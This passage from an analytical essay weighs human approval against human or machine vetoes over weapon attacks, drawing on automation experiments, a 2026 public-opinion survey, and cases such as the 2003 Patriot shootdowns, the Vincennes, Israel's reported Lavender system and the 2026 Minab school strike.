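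In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with a good machine, which classified 87% of items correctly, and a poor one, which classified 69% correctly. Half of the students did an easy version of the task, with little overlap between intact and defective items, and half did a hard version. In the second experiment, 30 more students did the hard version with two good machines. One had a threshold that suited the way the students were scored. The other flagged possible defects so readily that only about half of its red lights were correct.

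The researchers calculated the human share that an ideal student would have in each case, measured the actual share from the students' choices, and asked the students how much they had contributed.

| Task | Machine | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
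| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Good but over-alert | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the calculated and measured shares, and of 0.94 between the measured shares and what the students felt. The agreement is weaker than these figures suggest, because each correlation compares only six group averages and can be high despite a consistent error, such as the gap between 12% and 46%.

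The second experiment reproduced that gap, which is the most interesting result. Students with a hard task and a good machine overestimated their own ability and often overruled the light, when they should have followed it nearly always. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, while the machine's alone was 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the light. Yet the formula gives them almost four times the share of an ideal student. Part of their score came from their errors, as with the coin-tosser, though to a lesser extent.

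Unlike Holbrook's participants, who trusted a useless machine too much, these students trusted a good one too little. One likely reason is feedback, since the students saw the result of every choice and could keep looking at the rectangle for half a minute. Holbrook's participants saw no results and had nothing left to look at. A weapon's operator is probably more like them, because she may never learn who was in the truck. But feedback alone doesn't guarantee good judgment. The students had plenty of it and still misjudged themselves.

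The students' feelings about their contribution depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they actually contributed. If soldiers are similar, an operator who believes her weapon is excellent will feel less responsible for what it does, whether or not she has been checking it.

The researchers also asked whether a human who uses such a system "remains responsible for the classification process". The average answers to this question were higher, ranging from 4.3 to 5.9 out of 7 in the first experiment. Douer and Meyer rescale the two sets of answers, find the same pattern in both and conclude that people judge others as they judge themselves. But the rescaling hides how much higher the answers about responsibility were. The questions about the students' own contribution mostly asked how far they had relied on the machine, while this one used the word "responsible".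 Students who said they had relied heavily on the machine still tended to agree that a human in their position remains responsible, so people can apparently accept that someone contributed little and still hold her responsible.

### Wrong interventions and missed ones

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for imaginary accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver, who steered, and a second driver, who could override the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

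In a *bad intervention*, the main driver was doing the right thing and the second driver wrongly took over. People mostly blamed the second driver, whether human or machine. In a *missed intervention*, the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, so both had made errors. When one driver was a person and the other a machine, people blamed the machine less.

When a machine chooses the wrong target and an operator with a veto fails to stop the attack, she has missed an intervention. If people judge weapons as they judge cars, they will blame her and be more lenient toward the machine and, presumably, the company that built it. Douer and Meyer borrow the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people who absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The results give a manufacturer a selfish reason to recommend a human veto, even one that nobody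 could use in time.

A machine veto creates the opposite incentive. If a device wrongly blocks a soldier's shot and she dies, the blame falls on the device, because the soldier made no mistake. If the manufacturer leaves the device out and a soldier shoots a civilian, the error is the soldier's. This may be partly why armies and their suppliers have shown more interest in weapons that find targets than in weapons that can block a shot.

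Such blame, like legal liability, does not make an operator's silence a decision to attack. The respondents also learned from the story who had made a mistake, an advantage investigators rarely have. After a real strike, investigators may need months to establish whether the operator had enough time to see the error, and they may never establish it.

### What nine publics find acceptable

Roff and Moyes's first premise for human control was that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without such control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that tests something close to this. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three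 uses involved lethal force and three did not, and within each set the machine did progressively more by itself.

In all nine countries, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones. Among the lethal uses, they were most comfortable with software that identifies possible targets for air strikes and somewhat less comfortable with software that suggests attacks during combat. Of the six uses, people in every country gave the lowest rating to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

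The fully autonomous system was the least popular, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. These ratings don't show that the public finds the system unacceptable, so the premise looks too strong, at least for a system described as defensive and aimed at enemy units. Ratings would probably have been lower for a weapon that hunts for people in a city. An average near the middle can also result from a public divided between firm supporters and firm opponents.

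Jungherr and colleagues also asked who supports military AI. The strongest predictor by far was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a willingness to use military force. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. It did predict opposition to the fully autonomous system, though less strongly than views about AI's benefits predicted support. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. The researchers suggest that these people may see AI as powerful and fear that an enemy will have it first, but they cannot confirm this from the survey.

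The survey offers very little evidence on whether people would be satisfied with a human veto or would demand human approval. None of the six descriptions mentions an operator who watches and can intervene. The researchers treat the software that suggests attacks as having a human in the loop, but the question doesn't mention anybody approving the attacks. The six uses also differ in more than lethality and automation. For example, finding a safe evacuation route is popular for reasons unrelated to who makes the decision.

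Even a better-worded survey would record only what people accept. If nine in ten respondents said that a kill switch was enough, a government would learn that it could rely on one without losing votes, but an operator who never looked at the screen still would not have decided anything.

### Volunteers and hypothetical deaths

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and their mistakes killed no one. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble the way armed forces identify targets. It is hard to know which way this distorts the results. Someone about to kill real people may look more carefully than a student earning course credit, but she may also be exhausted and, as reports from recent wars suggest, have much less time than Holbrook's participants.

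A more specific problem is that errors were frequent in these experiments. Each of the pilots' eight descents contained a conflict, Holbrook's robot disagreed in half of the trials, and even the good machine in Tel Aviv misclassified 13% of items. A weapon good enough for an army to buy might select a wrong target once in several hundred attacks. Its operator would see correct selections for days or weeks before one she had to refuse, and an experiment with 12 trials, or even 100, can't show whether she would still be paying attention. Since people generally monitor reliable machines poorly, the experiments probably overestimate how well she would catch errors.

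These studies also don't make the main comparison. Ruff and colleagues compared approval with veto but measured how well people managed drones, while the studies that counted mistaken approvals had no veto group. Researchers could fill the gap by giving trained operators the same stream of targets under each rule, hiding a few that they should refuse, and recording where they looked as well as what they pressed. That would show how many wrongful attacks each rule lets through because operators judged badly and how many because they didn't judge at all.

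## What the record of real weapons shows

No armed force is known to have run that comparison in combat. But inquiries and press investigations have reconstructed some attacks that went wrong, including who proposed the target, what people knew and how long they had.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks. In the first incident a crew approved the launch, although people often cite both as cases of a machine firing by itself.

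On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the software in a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They checked for a friendly identification signal, received none and launched a missile that killed both airmen.

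The crew had little information beyond what the software gave them. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic and could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

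The board also found that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Under an approval rule, doing nothing would have been enough to save it. But the crew thought a missile was coming at them, and if they had been right, waiting might have killed them.

The second loss was a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how, after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire. That night a false ballistic missile track appeared, probably because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare, but the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired. Its missiles hit the F/A-18 and killed the pilot. US Central Command's inquiry concluded simply that the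 Patriot had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

On Scharre's account, the officer acted a moment before the launch, but she did not order an attack. The crew could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby or taking the battery out of automatic mode, but they had only seconds to think of it. A rule requiring human approval would have added one more decision, but it might not have saved the pilot, because the officer believed the ballistic missile was real and could have ordered the launch herself.

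In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and recommended that operators be more involved and have more control. That advice made sense for the F/A-18 shootdown but fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because the operators in that case were already involved and needed better information.

### The captain of the Vincennes

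On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the cruiser. The captain, Will Rogers, had full authority to defend his ship. He ordered two missiles fired, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that the ship had essentially no AI and that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

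The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. His crew had labelled the aircraft an Iranian F-14 fighter and told him it was descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a steady climb and a civilian transponder code. The inquiry thought that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part.

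Several people had the chance to object. An officer near Rogers called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but he was free to reject the advice. Rogers also told his superiors that he intended to fire, and they agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first. They could have refused, but they were relying on the crew's description of an attacking fighter.

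David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, had his own radar picture and had concluded that the aircraft was not a threat, as he later wrote in the US Naval Institute's magazine. But he was junior to Rogers, and the *Vincennes* did not need his agreement to fire. If it had, the passengers might have lived. A second key would have been much more useful in Carlson's hands than in the admiral's, because Carlson did not rely on the *Vincennes* for his information.

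A machine veto could also have used independent information, since the Aegis system correctly recorded the climb. The right rule for the machine is harder to determine. If it blocked fire on anything with a civilian code, an attacker would have a reason to transmit one. Blocking fire on climbing aircraft would be safer, though a fighter can climb and still launch a missile. Perhaps the most useful device would have blocked the launch for a few seconds and shown the captain that the reported descent disagreed with the recorded altitude.

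The Navy had a recent reason to fear hesitation. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired in its own defence. Officers who remembered that attack would not have welcomed a lock that could stop them from firing their missiles.

### Twenty seconds for a name

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that the software scored almost every resident on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that in the first weeks it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

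According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, found Lavender right in about 90% of cases and approved it for wide use. An officer then had to approve each name. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds a name, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

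The sources said that officers mostly used the time to check that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in these roles. This check could catch a mistake only if the target was not a man. The people Lavender reportedly flagged by mistake included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with a militant's name or nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most of them would have been men, so the check would have missed them. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names on it were wrong.

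An officer who doubted a name could apparently have refused it. But the sources said nobody required officers to check the raw intelligence or why the software had chosen a person, so they seldom had grounds for doubt. The information could also be out of date by the time of the attack. A second system alerted the army when a target entered his home, but sources described strikes on houses he had already left.

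The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to about what the software did, since a database that ranks people by combining sources could fit both descriptions. But they contradict each other about the human role, and no outside inquiry is known to have examined the records that would settle the question.

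Later reporting supports the officers' account in part. In December 2024 a soldier told the Washington Post that some troops had attacked people on Lavender's prediction without corroboration. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that in May of that year an Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. These figures suggest that most of the dead were civilians, but they don't show how many died because of a wrong name on Lavender's list. Officers also described rules that accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and people following those rules would have killed many civilians even if every name on the list had been correct.

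### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Minutes before the strike, teachers had started calling parents to collect their children. After the first missile, staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, and the second missile hit it.

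Specialists identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Israel nor Iran is known to have. In May the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and said the school was on an active base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Airwars records that he did not accept responsibility and that President Trump had blamed Iran.

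O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. By early July, leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the need to examine failures going back years had caused further delay. Without published findings, the account of the causes below relies mostly on unnamed officials.

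The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016 and gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. People briefed on the inquiry told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target when it reached Central Command. This could happen because, according to a former official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, analysts designate a building years in advance, with layers of oversight, but may not review the entry again until a strike is being considered. On this evidence, the target came from an old database entry. There is no good evidence that an AI system picked out the school.

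At least one person had noticed the change. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that an analyst had raised concerns in 2019, but officials did not heed them and kept revalidating the school as a target. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, describes a note that others missed because the military's systems did not share information. The difference matters for anyone designing a right to refuse, because the analyst needed more authority if officials read her concern and dismissed it, but needed a system that delivered it if they never saw it.

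Commanders had a later chance to stop the strikes. CNN's sources said that the targeting databases carried warnings that information on many Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved the strikes. A Chinese news agency's summary of the same reporting, 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, adds that staff under pressure first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats, leaving many lower-priority targets unchecked. A lawyer could not have vetoed the list, because in the usual American procedure, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), a lawyer informs the commander of the consequences and the commander decides.

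### What Maven did and did not do

The claim that the military relied too much on AI concerns the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Maven flags objects in images, and human analysts remain responsible for validating its labels, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command also used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven in the Iran campaign. O'Connor writes that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

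That comes to an average of one target every 86 seconds across two air forces and a navy working in parallel, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on Minab. No published account gives that time.

The most specific allegation comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises. Officials involved in the inquiry said that staff had used Maven to compress hours of vetting into minutes. Some at Central Command had expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not flag any for Minab. (Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and the headline goes too far, since the Pentagon has not published any conclusion.)

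Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. Erfan treats this as close to an admission, which seems unfair because a company can add a safeguard after a disaster without having caused it. But the new function does show that such a check was possible.

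The evidence for outdated intelligence is much stronger than the evidence for over-reliance on AI. Several news organisations have reported the outdated intelligence from their own sources, and anyone can compare the satellite images. The claim of over-reliance depends largely on officials speaking anonymously about an unpublished review, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, called AI's part in the strike unclear. If the officials are right, staff acted as if they had a machine veto when they had none. Smith had worried about this kind of reliance, but the machine in this case was not built to restrict an attack.

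A real machine veto could have compared two dates and blocked any strike on a building that nobody had checked for, say, a year, without needing to recognise a school. Someone would then have had to look at a recent image, such as one from December 2025 that showed people playing in the yard. The veto would also have delayed strikes on many old entries that were still military bases. A strike on a naval base can usually wait a day, though commanders planning a surprise attack would have minded the delay. The databases already held the warnings, but commanders could simply bypass them, which a veto would have prevented.

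There were also fewer people who could object. Erfan reports that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm prevention staff by about 90%, leaving one person out of ten at Central Command, and that no one on that staff reviewed the site. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems right if the reports are accurate, because checking a fixed building against a recent satellite picture takes very little effort.

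### The five attacks and the three rules

Since the two Patriot losses worked differently, the four cases give five rows.

| | What proposed the target | What a person did | Time to decide | Closest rule | Who else could have refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot software | Approved the launch | About 1 minute | Approval | Headquarters, but contact was poor |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot software | Readied the launchers in automatic mode | Seconds | Veto | The battery's crew |
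| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The ship's crew | Ordered the launch | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Command, subject to superiors | Superiors, who concurred |
| Lavender, 2023–24 (as reported) | Software | Approved each name | About 20 seconds | Approval | Unclear |
| Minab, 2026 (as reported) | An old database entry | Approved the strikes despite warnings | Not public | Command | Higher commanders; lawyers could only advise |

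A person acted before each of these attacks, and in four of the five the act was an order or an approval. None of these acts ensured an informed judgment about the target. If Smith's lower limit required only a human order, it would have excluded only the F/A-18 launch. To exclude the others, it must require that the order be informed. Even then the *Vincennes* is hard to classify, because Rogers had asked for information and received a good deal of it, much of it wrong.

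Time was short in four of the five cases, but more time would have helped in different ways. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed only to wait. Even with 20 minutes for each name on Lavender's list, an officer would also have needed access to the intelligence. In the fifth case, Minab, the military had about ten years to notice the fence.

No machine could block an order in any of these cases, so they give no direct evidence of how well a machine veto works. Minab and the *Vincennes* suggest where one might help, since a computer already held correct information that the people deciding did not use. In the Tornado's case the software caused the error, and a second device with the same classification criteria would have classified the aircraft the same way.

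Larry Lewis, a former adviser on civilian harm to the State and Defense Departments, told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He also said that armed forces rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

### Errors that nobody recorded

Investigators open a file when an attack kills the wrong people. When an operator sees children in a truck and refuses to fire, usually nobody writes a report. Suppose two units each carry out five wrongful strikes in a year, but operators in the first refuse 95 other wrongful proposed strikes and those in the second refuse one. The inquiries would describe five failures in each unit and could make the two look equally careless.

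Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on what one counts. Its batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so two of eleven engagements killed allies, which is an appalling rate. But the Defense Science Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries perhaps millions of chances to misidentify one. Neither figure shows how many times an operator spotted a false track and held fire.

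Averted errors occasionally become public. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The story became widely known only in the 1990s. It shows that a person can reject a machine's output under extreme pressure, but not how often people do, because famous cases, whether refusals or mistakes, are unrepresentative.

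Records of AI-assisted strikes may be worse still. An American military spokesperson said the armed forces have "no way of knowing" whether they used AI in particular strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If so, nobody can compare error rates with and without AI, even if they know which strikes went wrong. Lewis similarly argues that an army that does not assess the effects of its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

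It is also hard to know what would have happened under a different rule. The British board knew how the software reclassified tracks, so it could say that the Tornado would probably have survived a delay. Nobody can say as confidently what Rogers would have done if a device had blocked his first attempt to fire. He might have checked the altitude again, or he might have overridden the device at once because he believed an F-14 was a few miles away. An army could find out more by logging every refusal and every launch, with the reason and the time it took, and letting outsiders study the log.
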